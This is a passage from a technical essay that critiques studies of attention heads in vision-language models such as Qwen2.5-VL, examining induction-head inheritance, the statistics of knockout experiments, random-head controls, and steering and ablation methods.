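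Huang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the VLM's backbone. If the Qwen team instead built the VLM from the version without instruction tuning, both models would come from the same base model. Retention would still explain the overlap, but some of the differences would come from the text model's instruction tuning.

The small-model account predicts retention, so the result is some evidence for it. In the synthetic experiment, the second stage of training left previous-token strength almost unchanged. If visual training had reshuffled the heads of Qwen2.5-VL, that would have been evidence against the account. But many other accounts also predict retention, including the simple one that further training seldom changes any head's function much.

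In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval heads, which attend from a question to the evidence that answers it in a long prompt. They tested both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 128 text questions. Of the 58 highest-scoring heads in the VLM (the top 5 per cent), 46 (79 per cent) were also in the text model's top 5 per cent, compared with about three expected by chance. In a similar comparison of Gemma3-12B before and after instruction tuning, 34 of 39 heads (87 per cent) stayed in the top group. The gap between the two percentages means little because the models differ, but high retention evidently isn't specific to learning about images or to induction circuits.

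Huang and colleagues could have tested whether their result is specific to in-context learning by ranking heads on an unrelated pattern, such as attention to the first token of the prompt. If seven of ten heads matched there as well, the overlap would mostly reflect how little training changes attention in general.

Comparisons between VLMs that share a backbone give more direct evidence about how heads use images. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with InternVL3-8B, a model from another team that is also built on Qwen2.5-7B but has a different vision encoder, projector and instruction tuning. The heads that locate visual information have similar layer and head numbers in both models, as they do in two other pairs, one built on Qwen3-8B and one on Llama-3. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports a similar match for "pointer heads", whose attention picks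 out the relevant image among several. The three strongest pointer heads were the same within each backbone group, and the 8-billion-parameter models shared 86 of their top 100.

So when two teams add vision to the same language model, the same heads tend to do the visual work, even though the visual training differs. This is better evidence than the Open-MI overlap that the language model determines which heads process images, but it concerns finding images and visual details. Neither comparison tests whether the heads match a new image to a labelled example.

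### Why only seven of ten

Three of the VLM's ten strongest previous-token heads fell outside the backbone's top 20. Training may have changed them, but the difference in prompts could also explain this, as could noise, since sixteen prompts is a small sample. Huang and colleagues also report the following scores for the 3B VLM, from a version of the analysis that used a different induction score.

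| Rank | Previous-token head (layer, head) | Strength | Induction head (layer, head) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19, 11 | 0.1047 | 17, 10 | 0.0091 |
| 2 | 19, 1 | 0.0738 | 5, 9 | 0.0073 |
| 3 | 31, 9 | 0.0623 | 5, 14 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 0.0582 | 3, 6 | 0.0059 |
| 5 | 19, 5 | 0.0516 | 31, 10 | 0.0054 |
| 6 | 2, 13 | 0.0491 | 22, 14 | 0.0054 |
| 7 | 24, 15 | 0.0461 | 3, 13 | 0.0049 |
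| 8 | 15, 9 | 0.0456 | 6, 6 | 0.0048 |
| 9 | 18, 11 | 0.0450 | 17, 11 | 0.0043 |
| 10 | 18, 15 | 0.0419 | 6, 9 | 0.0043 |

The first four previous-token heads are the same as before, but the fifth is now layer 19, head 5 instead of layer 2, head 13. The scores from fifth place down are so close that a few different prompts could reorder them. Ranking the VLM's heads on two separate batches of prompts would show how much the ranking changes with the prompts alone, and seven shared heads out of ten might be close to the most overlap we could expect.

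The low scores are more surprising than their order. The strongest previous-token head in Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives the preceding token only about a tenth of its attention on average. A head that always attended only to the preceding token would score close to 1.

### One token per item, or hundreds

The scores may be low because they are averaged over prompts that consist mostly of image tokens. The small model's sequence differs from an Open-MI prompt in several ways that affect both measures.

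| | Small model, two modalities | Qwen2.5-VL on Open-MI |
|---|---|---|
| An image-like item | One token | Many tokens, 256 for an image of 448 by 448 pixels |
| The token before a label | The secondary item | The end of the question, or formatting |
| A label | One token | A name of one or more tokens |
| The position that predicts the answer | The query's secondary item | Text after the query image |

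Suppose a prompt contains three images of that size and 90 text tokens, 858 tokens in all. A head that always attended to the previous token in text, and never did so within images, would score about 0.10. A head that ignored the previous token in text but gave 12 per cent of its attention to the preceding patch inside each image would score about the same, so the score doesn't distinguish the two. The first head could take part in an induction circuit. The second mostly relates a patch to its neighbour on the left, which may help with edges or textures but doesn't help link a photo to its name.

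In the backbone's text prompts, by contrast, the first head would score near 1 and the second near 0. Heads that rank high in both models are therefore probably like the first. The mismatch in prompts makes their overlap somewhat more impressive. The mismatch also offers a benign explanation for the heads that dropped out, which may look one step back only in images.

Position encoding may also make a previous-token head for text less effective inside an image. Cheng and colleagues found that such heads in released models rely almost entirely on rotary position terms that peak at a distance of one. In text, moving back one token changes all three of Qwen2.5-VL's position numbers. Moving back one patch within an image row changes only the width number, so the coordinate pairs assigned to time and height don't help distinguish the preceding patch from the current one. A head that depends on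 those pairs would lose part of its preference for the previous token. Reporting separate averages for text and image positions would test this conjecture, which is based on the two designs.

Even a perfect previous-token head for text could not link a name to its image by itself, because the words of the question come between them. If the tokenizer splits "perpo" into two tokens, the head attends from the second token only to the first.

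The induction score has a similar gap at the other end of the prompt. The small model predicts from the position of the query item, whereas Qwen2.5-VL predicts from the last position, in text that comes after the query image. To choose by visual similarity, the induction head needs a summary of the query image at that last position, which other heads must have moved there. When a name spans several tokens, averaging over all of them also dilutes the score, because only the first token is the right one to copy at the start of the answer.

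The matching step differs between the two models. In the text prompts, the same word can identify both the example and the query, so a head that matches repeated words could find the answer. The VLM has to recognise that two different photos both show dogs. Huang and colleagues' other induction score, used for the strengths in the table above, depends on literal repetition even in the VLM. It measures attention to positions just after an earlier occurrence of the same token, averaged over every token in the prompt. This is the usual notion of induction in text, but it suits photographs poorly because two photos of dogs need not share any identical patch.

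Li and colleagues faced a similar problem. Earlier studies of text models identified retrieval heads by whether they copied words from the evidence into the answer, but an image contains no such words to copy. Li and colleagues instead summed each head's attention over all the tokens of the evidence, so an entire image counts as one unit. They also subtracted the attention that the same evidence received when they replaced the question with "N/A", because some positions attract attention regardless of the question.

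Both ideas would suit Open-MI. Instead of attention to the previous token, one could sum the attention from each name to all the patches of its own image and subtract the attention to the other example's image. This would measure the link between label and item, as previous-token strength does in the small model. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* gives some reason to expect single heads to show this link. In that paper, the attention of one pointer head, chosen on a controlled test, identified the right image among ten 79 to 84 per cent of the time on a different, more natural benchmark.

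A search for two known attention patterns can also miss heads that matter more. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task as a whole, in 12 language models. It found that few-shot learning depended mainly on function-vector heads. Induction heads seem better suited to Open-MI than to many few-shot tasks, because Open-MI requires copying an invented name, but the rankings can't rule out other kinds of heads being involved.

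### Whether the first head feeds the second

In an induction circuit, the previous-token head must feed the induction head, so it has to sit in an earlier layer.

Many pairs in the table of strengths fail this requirement. The three strongest previous-token heads are in layers 19, 19 and 31, while eight of the ten induction heads are in layer 17 or earlier and can't receive anything from them. Most of the possible circuits would have to start from weaker heads, such as layer 1, head 1 or layer 2, head 13. The table doesn't refute the circuit, because the leading induction heads may well be in later layers under the induction score based on answer positions. But it does show that the strongest heads of each type don't necessarily connect to each other.

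In one experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, Li and colleagues blocked retrieval heads' attention from the question and answer tokens to the evidence, and left the rest of those heads' computation intact. Retrieval became substantially worse for both text and images, which indicates that information about the evidence travels through these heads. The experiment doesn't identify the earlier components that enable the heads to find the evidence, which would be needed to establish an induction circuit.

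Path patching, a form of activation patching, could test it by changing what one component receives from another while leaving its other inputs unchanged. The test could use two prompts that differ only in which photo accompanies which name. The first pairs a dog with "dax" and a bus with "perpo", and the second swaps the photos. Both end with a new photo of a dog, so a working induction head should attend to "dax" in the first prompt and to "perpo" in the second.

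The researcher runs both prompts and stores the output of the candidate previous-token head at every position. In a further run of the first prompt, the researcher changes only the input from which the induction head computes its keys. If r_j is the residual stream at position *j*, o_j the previous-token head's contribution to it, and o*_j the same head's contribution in the second prompt, the new input is

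r′_j = r_j − o_j + o*_j

Everything else stays the same, including the induction head's query and values. If the induction head's attention shifts from "dax" towards "perpo", it uses information from the earlier head to pick an example. If its attention doesn't shift, the choice doesn't depend on that direct connection, even if both heads score well on their own.

Because heads in Qwen2.5-VL share keys in groups, the change must apply only to the induction head under test, or it will also affect the other heads in its group. It would also make sense to test every earlier head as the sender, not only those with a high previous-token score. For an induction head in layer 17, that means 272 heads, a manageable number. The search might find a head that attends directly from the position of the name to the image, skipping the words of the question in between. Qwen2.5-VL would then perform the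 same two steps as the small model, but a ranking by previous-token attention would miss the head that performs the first step.

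## Removing the heads, and comparing them with random ones

Huang and colleagues tested P2's causal claim by removing the top five previous-token heads and the top five induction heads from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, separately and then together. This test was needed because the matching head numbers don't show that Qwen2.5-VL uses the inherited heads to learn from examples.

### The knockout

In every layer, each of the 16 heads produces a vector z_h of 128 numbers at each position. The model joins the 16 vectors end to end and multiplies the result by the output matrix W_O, which gives the sum of the heads' separate contributions:

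W_O [z_1, …, z_16] = Σ_h W_O^(h) z_h

To remove a head, Huang and colleagues set its z_h to zero just before this multiplication, which deletes only that head's term. This happens after the attention step, so it doesn't change the keys and values that the head shares with other heads. They scored the model on 50 held-out Open-MI queries.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
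|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | – |
| Five previous-token heads | 0.65 | 38% |
| Five induction heads | 0.58 | 67% |
| All ten | 0.56 | 75% |

In the last column, chance is 0.50, the score for guessing between the two names in the prompt. The intact model scores 0.24 above chance and loses 0.16 of this margin without the induction heads. Huang and colleagues conclude that the heads are causally responsible for multimodal ICL and that the induction heads dominate the effect.

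The starting accuracy of 0.74 is puzzling, because the same intact model scores 58.75 per cent on Open-MI elsewhere in the paper. A model with a true accuracy of 58.75 per cent would get 37 or more of 50 queries right only about 2 per cent of the time, so the two tests probably differ in the number of examples, the scoring or some other setting. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. An explanation would be useful, because the intact model's score in one test is about the same as the damaged model's score in the other.

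### What fifty queries can show

On 50 queries, accuracies of 0.74 and 0.58 mean 37 and 29 correct answers. If the two scores came from separate sets of queries, the usual test would divide the difference by its standard error, using the pooled accuracy of 0.66:

z = (0.74 − 0.58) / √(0.66 × 0.34 × 2/50) ≈ 1.7

The two-sided p-value is about 0.09, which falls short of the conventional threshold of 0.05.

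However, Huang and colleagues apparently used the same 50 queries throughout, which allows a paired test. This test looks only at the queries where the knockout changed whether the answer was right. Suppose the model lost *l* correct answers and gained *g*. If the knockout made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the two-sided p-value would be

p = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{g} C(l + g, k) / 2^{l+g}

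where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The published accuracies fix only the net loss of eight answers, and several combinations produce it.

| Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |

So the evidence for the induction heads could be fairly strong or rather weak, depending on numbers the paper doesn't give. Publishing the result for each query in each condition would settle this without a new experiment. More queries would also help. With 200 queries and the same proportions as in the last row, the model would lose 48 answers and gain 16, and p would be below 0.001.

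The evidence for the previous-token heads is weaker. An accuracy of 0.65 isn't possible on 50 equally weighted queries, since 32 correct answers give 0.64 and 33 give 0.66. It may be a misprint, an average over several runs, or a score on a different number of queries. If 32 or 33 answers were correct, the net loss was five or four. Even if no wrong answers became correct, p would be 0.06 or 0.13, so this knockout can't reach the conventional significance threshold on its own.

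The same problem affects the claim that the induction heads dominate. The two separate knockouts differ by only three or four correct answers, and the lowest p-values those differences could give are 0.25 and 0.13.

Removing both kinds of head together could in principle show whether they belong to one circuit. If they contributed independently, accuracy should fall by about 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, to 0.49. If the previous-token heads matter only because they feed the induction heads, removing both should lower accuracy no further than removing the induction heads alone, to 0.58. The observed 0.56 is closer to the single-circuit prediction. But it is only three or four answers away from 0.49, and accuracy had little room to fall further because a model guessing between two names would still score about 0.50.

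Huang and colleagues call the transfer to large models a "qualitative bridge" in their limitations section, which fits this evidence. They go too far in the appendix, where they present the head-level account as "the right level of description even at production scale".

### Two kinds of failure

Removing either head left the small model scoring far below what it would get by copying one of the prompt's labels at random. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing heads only lowers the score toward that random-copying level, so the damaged model probably still copies a name from the prompt but often picks the wrong one.

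The two-step account predicts that removing the previous-token heads makes the model guess in this way, while removing the induction heads leaves it with neither name and an accuracy close to zero. So if Qwen2.5-VL was free to write any word, other heads must still have supplied the names after the top five induction heads were removed. These could be weaker induction heads, or heads that encode the task in some other way.

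If Huang and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two names, a model with no access to either would also score about 0.50, and the knockout couldn't distinguish the two failures. They could resolve this by reporting how often the damaged model's unrestricted answers are one of the two names (context-label accuracy).

### The missing comparison with random heads

The knockout table has no row for randomly chosen heads, so we don't know how much of the loss comes from removing these particular heads and how much from removing any ten heads.

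A fair random set should come from the same layers as the heads under test, because heads in different layers can differ in how much the rest of the model relies on them. The five previous-token heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B include one in layer 1 and one in layer 2. Nearly the whole decoder comes after these two, so removing them could disturb many computations that have nothing to do with learning from examples. A layer-matched set would contain two other heads from layer 19 and one other head each from layers 1, 2 and 31. There are

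C(14, 2) × 15 × 15 × 15 = 307,125

such sets, so there is no shortage of controls.

Removing five random heads might well do little damage here, since five is less than one per cent of the total. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, the comparison of models with a shared backbone, gives some indirect evidence. It mainly studies "visual retrieval heads", which find the part of an image that a prompt refers to. It tested their causal role in eleven VLMs by masking the top 20 in each and comparing the result with masking 20 random heads.

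To find these heads, Park and colleagues gave each model a photograph and a description of one object in it, and asked for the coordinates of a box around the object. They scored each head by how much attention went from the answer tokens to the image tokens inside the correct box. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the 20 highest-scoring heads reduced accuracy to about 7 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when they masked 20 random heads. With the highest-scoring heads masked, the model usually still wrote a valid box but put it in the wrong place. So these heads seem to be needed for finding the object but not for writing the answer.

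The same 20 heads also mattered for seven sets of ordinary questions about images. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in per cent.

| Benchmark | Intact | 20 random heads masked | 20 visual retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAW (attributes) | 63.8 | 63.7 | 40.5 |
| Spatial457 (spatial reasoning) | 68.2 | 67.2 | 36.0 |
| SpatialRGPT (spatial reasoning) | 36.1 | 39.5 | 21.8 |
| CV-Bench (visual perception) | 75.1 | 71.9 | 53.3 |
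| MMStar (mixed questions) | 58.3 | 56.8 | 47.9 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 83.9 | 84.1 | 61.5 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 71.5 | 72.0 | 61.7 |

Removing 20 random heads, about 2.6 per cent of this model's total, changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points in either direction. By that standard, the 16-point fall after removing five induction heads is unlikely to be damage that removing any five heads would cause. But the random heads were tested on counting objects, and removing random heads might do more harm when the model has to use labelled examples.

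*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* also ran a causal test, which identified the top 20 heads in one VLM and masked the heads with the same numbers in another VLM built on the same language model. For a pair built on Llama-3, this reduced accuracy at locating objects from 68.8 to 0.0 per cent in one model and from 85.8 to 5.8 per cent in the other. Huang and colleagues could test inheritance the same way, by identifying the top-ranked heads in the text-only Qwen2.5-3B and removing the heads with the same numbers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. If this harmed ICL as much as removing heads chosen in the VLM itself did, the case for an inherited circuit would be much stronger.

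### Gaze heads

A knockout tests whether a model needs certain heads. Researchers can also change where heads attend and see whether the answer follows, which is called steering. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads. They showed the model comic strips of six panels, asked about each panel in turn, and scored every head by the attention it gave to the panel in question:

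GazeScore = (1/6) Σ_{k=1}^{6} A(k, k)

Here A(k, j) is the attention from the last token of the prompt to all of panel *j* when the question is about panel *k*. Gandikota and Bau call the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads. When the model described a whole strip without being told where to look, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the description.

For the causal test, Gandikota and Bau forced the gaze heads to attend to one panel while the model answered a question about the strip. Another language model judged which panel the answer described. The answer matched the chosen panel 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent when they steered random heads and 16.7 per cent expected by chance. Steering only five gaze heads gave a match 36 per cent of the time, and steering all 1,152 heads produced gibberish.

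*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) gives independent evidence about what gaze heads do. It divides a task about a sequence of images into steps and identifies heads for each. Of the 32 heads for reading the next image, 23 were among the 100 published gaze heads, compared with about three expected by chance. None of the 16 heads for the language step were among them, and the heads for the other steps overlapped with them little more than expected by chance. Gaze heads therefore seem to perform one part of the process, reading from a chosen place in the image, and may not be the heads that choose the place.

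Kadir and Sonntag (2026) say in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* that both studies used only one set of random heads per comparison. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Gandikota and Bau drew theirs from layers 20 to 35. One set doesn't show how much random sets vary, and the two studies also used different tests, so their claims are hard to compare. Kadir and Sonntag applied both kinds of test to both ways of finding heads, with many random sets for each.

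### Twelve ways to find heads

Kadir and Sonntag worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B. They scored each head by the attention it sends from a set of text positions Q to the image tokens T of the region that the question is about:

M = E[ (1/|Q|) Σ_{i∈Q} Σ_{j∈T} A(i → j) ]

where E is the average over examples. They varied three choices that earlier studies had made in different ways:

- **The question** either names a position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or describes an object ("Find the truck.").
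- **The source of attention**, Q, is the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the answer.
- **The images** are comic panels or photographs, in both cases arranged in strips of six.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings, and Kadir and Sonntag took the top 100 heads from each. The gaze score corresponds to a question about position, with attention measured from the last token. Visual retrieval heads correspond to a description, with attention measured from the answer or the question.

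The top 100 heads differed considerably between settings. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of them. The median overlap was 84 heads between comics and photographs, 55 between types of question, and 49 between sources of attention. It is therefore misleading to speak of "the" visual heads of a model without saying how the researchers found them.

### Testing whether heads can steer an answer and whether the model needs them

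For the steering test, Kadir and Sonntag arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and asked a multiple-choice question with one option for each photograph. They steered a set of heads by adding a bias β to its attention scores for the chosen photograph and subtracting β for the other three, before the softmax. Their steering score, which they call CERS, compares two runs on the same question:

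CERS = E[ P(c | heads steered to the correct photo) − P(c | heads steered to a wrong photo) ]

P(c) is the probability of the correct letter among the four options. A score of 1 would mean the heads fully control the answer, and a score near 0 would mean their direction makes no difference. Since both runs use equally strong steering, damage that doesn't depend on the direction cancels out.

In the masking test, the model sees one photograph and has to say which of four things it shows. Kadir and Sonntag stop the chosen heads from attending to the image and measure the drop in the probability of the correct letter. They repeat this with a photograph that shows none of the options, where the model can only guess. The necessity score, NCS, is the difference between the two drops:

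NCS = E[ P(c) − P(c | masked) ]_matching photo − E[ P(c) − P(c | masked) ]_other photo

On average, masking made almost no difference on the non-matching photos, so NCS was about the same as the drop on the matching ones.

Each of the 12 sets had at least 20 random sets to compare with, drawn from the same layers in the same numbers. If *b* of R random sets do at least as well as the set under test, its p-value is

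p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 0.5 with one random set and 1/21, or 0.048, with 20. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 settings at once and needed much smaller p-values to rule out chance, so they drew 250 random sets for the two most promising settings. These are the scores of the selected heads, with comics first and photographs second in each pair.

| Question names | Attention read from | NCS (masking) | CERS (steering) | Mean CERS of random heads |
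|---|---|---|---|---|
| A position | Last token | −0.009 / −0.002 | −0.003 / 0.159 | −0.039 / 0.092 |
| A position | Question | 0.043 / 0.036 | 0.139 / 0.169 | 0.061 / −0.056 |
| A position | Answer | 0.017 / 0.038 | 0.033 / 0.073 | −0.079 / 0.025 |
| An object | Last token | 0.002 / −0.002 | −0.303 / −0.132 | 0.303 / 0.257 |
| An object | Question | 0.116 / 0.126 | 0.173 / 0.148 | −0.086 / 0.147 |
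| An object | Answer | 0.030 / 0.010 | 0.078 / 0.102 | 0.173 / 0.084 |

#### Necessity

The heads that Kadir and Sonntag found from the question's attention were the most necessary. All four sets of these heads beat all 20 of their random sets in the masking test, while none of the four last-token sets did. The two sets that combined a description with attention from the question also beat all 250 random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. Their p-value was 0.048 after correction for the 12 comparisons. The mean NCS of random heads was within 0.004 of zero in every setting.

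The effect is very reliable but not large. Masking the strongest set of 100 heads reduced the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to 0.883, so the model could usually recognise the photograph without them.

Kadir and Sonntag also masked sets of heads chosen to cause general damage, including three whole layers and 400 random heads, and the NCS was at most 0.025. Masking the 100 heads with the most attention to images gave an NCS of −0.002, so high attention to the image was not enough to produce a high score. A separate test on grids of photographs compared hiding the correct photograph from the heads with hiding a wrong one. The effect was 25 to 53 per cent of the largest possible for heads found from the question or the answer, and at most 1 per cent for last-token heads.

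Masking the strongest set of heads only at the question and answer options had as much effect as masking it everywhere, while masking it only at the last token had no effect. The model had evidently moved the visual information into the text tokens before the last one. This may also explain why *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* got its best results from the attention from the answer tokens. A model that writes out coordinates can keep attending to the image as it writes, but Kadir and Sonntag measured only the first token of the answer.

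The result is somewhat relevant to Open-MI, because Huang and colleagues also ranked induction heads by attention from the last token. That ranking is a sensible way to find heads that fetch a name, but it could miss the heads that compare the photographs if the model does this earlier, at the words of the final question.

The necessity result also holds in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, where the heads found with a description and attention from the question beat all 20 random sets (NCS of 0.054 and 0.029, respectively). In Qwen2-VL-7B, however, one last-token set also beat all 20, so last-token heads can be necessary.

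#### Steering

None of the 12 sets steered better than its layer-matched random sets, with p-values from 0.14 to 1. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, while the best selected set reached 0.173. Comparing against only one random set could therefore have made the selected heads look better or worse than random, depending on the draw.

However, four of the sets found with questions about position did beat all 20 random sets when Kadir and Sonntag also matched the heads on attention to images, though those random sets varied just as widely. The main result also depends on very strong steering. Kadir and Sonntag used β = 10,000, the default in the released gaze-head code. In a pilot with β = 3, the two most necessary sets had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, compared with averages of −0.103 and 0.204 for random heads. They used only five random sets for each, so the p-value could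 not be lower than 1/6, but the differences are large enough to justify a proper test.

Steering strength may matter because attention weights must sum to one. Adding 3 to a token's attention score multiplies its weight, relative to unbiased text, by e³, or about 20. Adding 10,000 leaves practically no attention for anything else, including text. Strong steering therefore also removes the information the heads were taking from the text, and this damage may hide differences in how well they direct the model to an image.

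These results don't refute the 83.1 per cent that Gandikota and Bau reported, because Kadir and Sonntag used a different task and measure. Gandikota and Bau also repeated their comparison on nine other models, and gaze heads did better than random heads in all of them, which a lucky choice of random heads can't easily explain. But in several models the random heads scored below 2 per cent, while a model unaffected by the steering should score about one in six. Gibberish counted as a miss, so steering random heads probably often broke these models' output. The large gap may therefore partly reflect how well the model can still write after the intervention.

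### A controlled version of the Open-MI knockout

Kadir and Sonntag recommend comparing selected heads with many random sets, matched on layer and on attention to images, and reporting where the selected set falls among them. They also recommend testing heads chosen to cause general damage, varying the number of heads, and checking that a benchmark doesn't reveal its answers. Researchers who make claims about a set of heads should state the question, the images and the source of attention used to select them.

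Most of this would be easy to do for Open-MI. With 99 random sets and 50 queries, Qwen2.5-VL-3B would answer 4,950 short questions, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.01. If removing random sets left accuracy around 0.74 and almost never lowered it to 0.58, the induction heads would clearly matter more for accuracy than random heads.

Kadir and Sonntag's random sets are a risky basis for assuming this result, because their main tests blocked only the heads' attention to images, while Huang and colleagues removed everything the heads contributed. When Kadir and Sonntag masked the text attention of 200 random heads on a question that needed no image, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.72. Masking five heads should do much less damage than masking 200, which were 17 per cent of the model's heads, but interfering with random heads is not always harmless.

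A further control would test whether the induction heads are specific to learning from examples. After removing the heads, the researchers could show the model the same photographs without examples and ask for the objects' ordinary names. If it still recognised dogs and buses but could no longer choose between "dax" and "perpo", the heads would matter for using the examples. If it also became worse at recognising the objects, that would explain part of the loss in Open-MI.

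Removing the top 1, 2, 5, 10 and then 20 heads in the ranking would show whether five is a natural cut-off or just a convenient number. It would also show whether the model eventually stops producing either name, as the small model apparently did.

### Zero, average and self-repair

Random heads control for the number and layers of the heads removed, but not for the method of removal. A head's output can be split into its average over many prompts, z̄, and the part that varies with the prompt:

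z = z̄ + (z − z̄)

Setting z to zero removes both its average, z̄, and the part that varies. The average carries no information about which name is right, but later layers may rely on it as a constant, so removing it could make ICL worse even if the head doesn't affect the choice of name. Mean ablation, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* prefers, replaces z with z̄ and so removes only the part that varies. Resample ablation replaces z with the head's actual output from another prompt.

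Kadir and Sonntag cite earlier work showing that judgements about whether a circuit explains a model's behaviour depend on the ablation method and the metric. They list mean and resample ablation as natural extensions of their study. Huang and colleagues used only zero ablation. In Open-MI, photographs of different sizes shift the positions of all later tokens, so mean ablation would have to average over tokens with the same role, such as the first token of a name or the last token of the prompt.

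Zero ablation may exaggerate a head's importance, but self-repair, in which the rest of the model makes up for some of what the removed part did, can hide it. For instance, a later head might attend more strongly to "dax" when an earlier head hasn't delivered that name. Normalisation can have a similar effect. Each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, so if removing a head shortens the stream's vector, the remaining contributions become larger after rescaling.

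Let D be the model's preference for the right name, measured as its raw output score (logit) for "dax" minus that for "perpo". If the head contributes d to this preference directly and the rest of the model makes up r after its removal, the knockout changes the preference by

ΔD = −d + r

A small change after removing a head can mean that the head did little, or that it did a lot and the model compensated. Kadir and Sonntag similarly note that, in steering, a model may need a route that is too redundant to redirect on its own. For Open-MI, researchers could estimate d separately by measuring how far the head's output at the last position pushes the intact model towards "dax" over "perpo". If d is large and the knockout changes little, self-repair is a likely explanation.

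This estimate covers only a head's direct contribution to the answer, so it suits induction heads better than previous-token heads, which are supposed to work through other heads. Removing a head from an earlier layer also leaves more layers that could compensate, with 34 after layer 1 and only four after layer 31.

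## Claims about training, size and data

The other predictions that Huang and colleagues carry over from the small transformer are about how training shapes a model's weights. They expect multimodal training to refine the induction heads and larger decoders to learn better from image-text examples, and they trace in-context learning (ICL) to certain statistics of the training data. A knockout requires only the finished weights of one model, but testing these claims requires checkpoints from the middle of training or several models that differ in only one respect. Vision-language models are usually released without either.

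### What the Qwen team has disclosed

The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the training data by category and volume.

| Phase | Data added | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (vision encoder only) | Image captions, visual knowledge, text recognition | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | Pure text, documents that mix images and text, questions about images, video, object locations, agent tasks | 2 trillion |
| 3 | Long videos, long documents, long agent tasks | 0.6 trillion |

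The second phase probably matters most for ICL, because a document with several images and text between them most resembles an Open-MI prompt among the data listed. But we can't work out from the total of 2 trillion tokens how many kinds of object appeared in such documents, or how often one kind recurred within a document. Outsiders can't count these themselves either, because the team also used in-house datasets for the vision encoder.

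Comparing Qwen2.5-VL with its predecessor doesn't help much either, because any difference in ICL could come from one of several changes. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) reports that the earlier model was built on the language model Qwen2, took its vision encoder from an existing one, and was pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Qwen2.5-VL has a different language model and a vision encoder trained from scratch, and it was pretrained on 4.1 trillion tokens.

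### Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on Open-MI

Since Huang and colleagues couldn't observe the original training, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B further and watched the heads. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to selected matrices. In place of a matrix W, the model uses

W′ = W + (s/r) B A

where B has only *r* columns, A has only *r* rows, and *s* is a scaling constant. With *r* = 16, the correction to a query matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in the matrix itself. Huang and colleagues applied LoRA to the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads, with *s* = 32.

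They trained on 100 Open-MI examples, one per step for 500 steps, or five passes through the set. They computed the training loss only on the answer. Every 25 steps, they tested the model on 16 other examples and measured the top five previous-token heads and the top five induction heads from their earlier ranking.

ICL accuracy started at a moderate level and rose substantially before leveling off. The average previous-token strength stayed flat, while induction strength rose with accuracy. Context-label accuracy (CLA), the share of answers that are one of the names in the prompt, was 1.0 throughout. These results match the second stage of the small-model experiment, and Huang and colleagues write that the heads refine "exactly as in the synthetic setting".

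The evaluation set has only 16 queries, which is very small for such a strong conclusion. Each answer is worth 6.25 percentage points, and a model that gets 12 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent. On a paired test, the model would need to gain six correct answers (37.5 points) and lose none for p to fall below 0.05. Testing every 25 steps adds little information because it reuses the same 16 queries, even if the resulting curve looks smooth.

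The CLA result also indicates that, before any fine-tuning, the intact model answered all 16 queries with one of the two names, so its mistakes came from picking the wrong one. If Huang and colleagues let the model answer freely, this supports their use of 0.50 as the baseline for the intact model. It doesn't show what the model writes after a knockout.

The rise in induction strength is some evidence that the five tracked heads contribute to the improvement, but many accounts of the model would predict such a rise. LoRA changed only the attention matrices, so the model could improve only by changing where its heads attend or what they copy. The training also rewarded the right name directly, and the heads that Huang and colleagues tracked already attended to names. The rise was still not guaranteed, because other heads might have produced the whole improvement while these five stayed the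 same.

The flat previous-token strength is even less informative, because the measure averages over all tokens. Suppose the two names in the earlier 858-token prompt take up four tokens. If a head went from never attending one token back at those four positions to always doing so, its average strength would rise by only 4/857, or about 0.005. A complete change in the copying step would hardly show on the curve.

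Huang and colleagues also tracked only heads they had selected before training, so they would have missed any new induction head that fine-tuning built elsewhere. Scoring all 576 heads at each checkpoint would show whether the old heads improved more than the others. Knocking out the old heads before and after training would be a more direct test. If training refined those heads, removing them should also remove the improvement.

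The largest problem is that the two models start from different points. The small model's decoder had received no input from the secondary modality when its second stage began. Before the LoRA test, Qwen2.5-VL had already processed 2.6 trillion tokens in the two phases after the encoder-only one, so any refinement of a text circuit for images could have happened then. The test shows what happens when a capable VLM is fine-tuned on one task. To repeat the small model's second stage, researchers would have to attach a vision encoder to the text-only Qwen2.5-3B and save checkpoints from the first image onwards.

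### The size test on VL-ICL Bench

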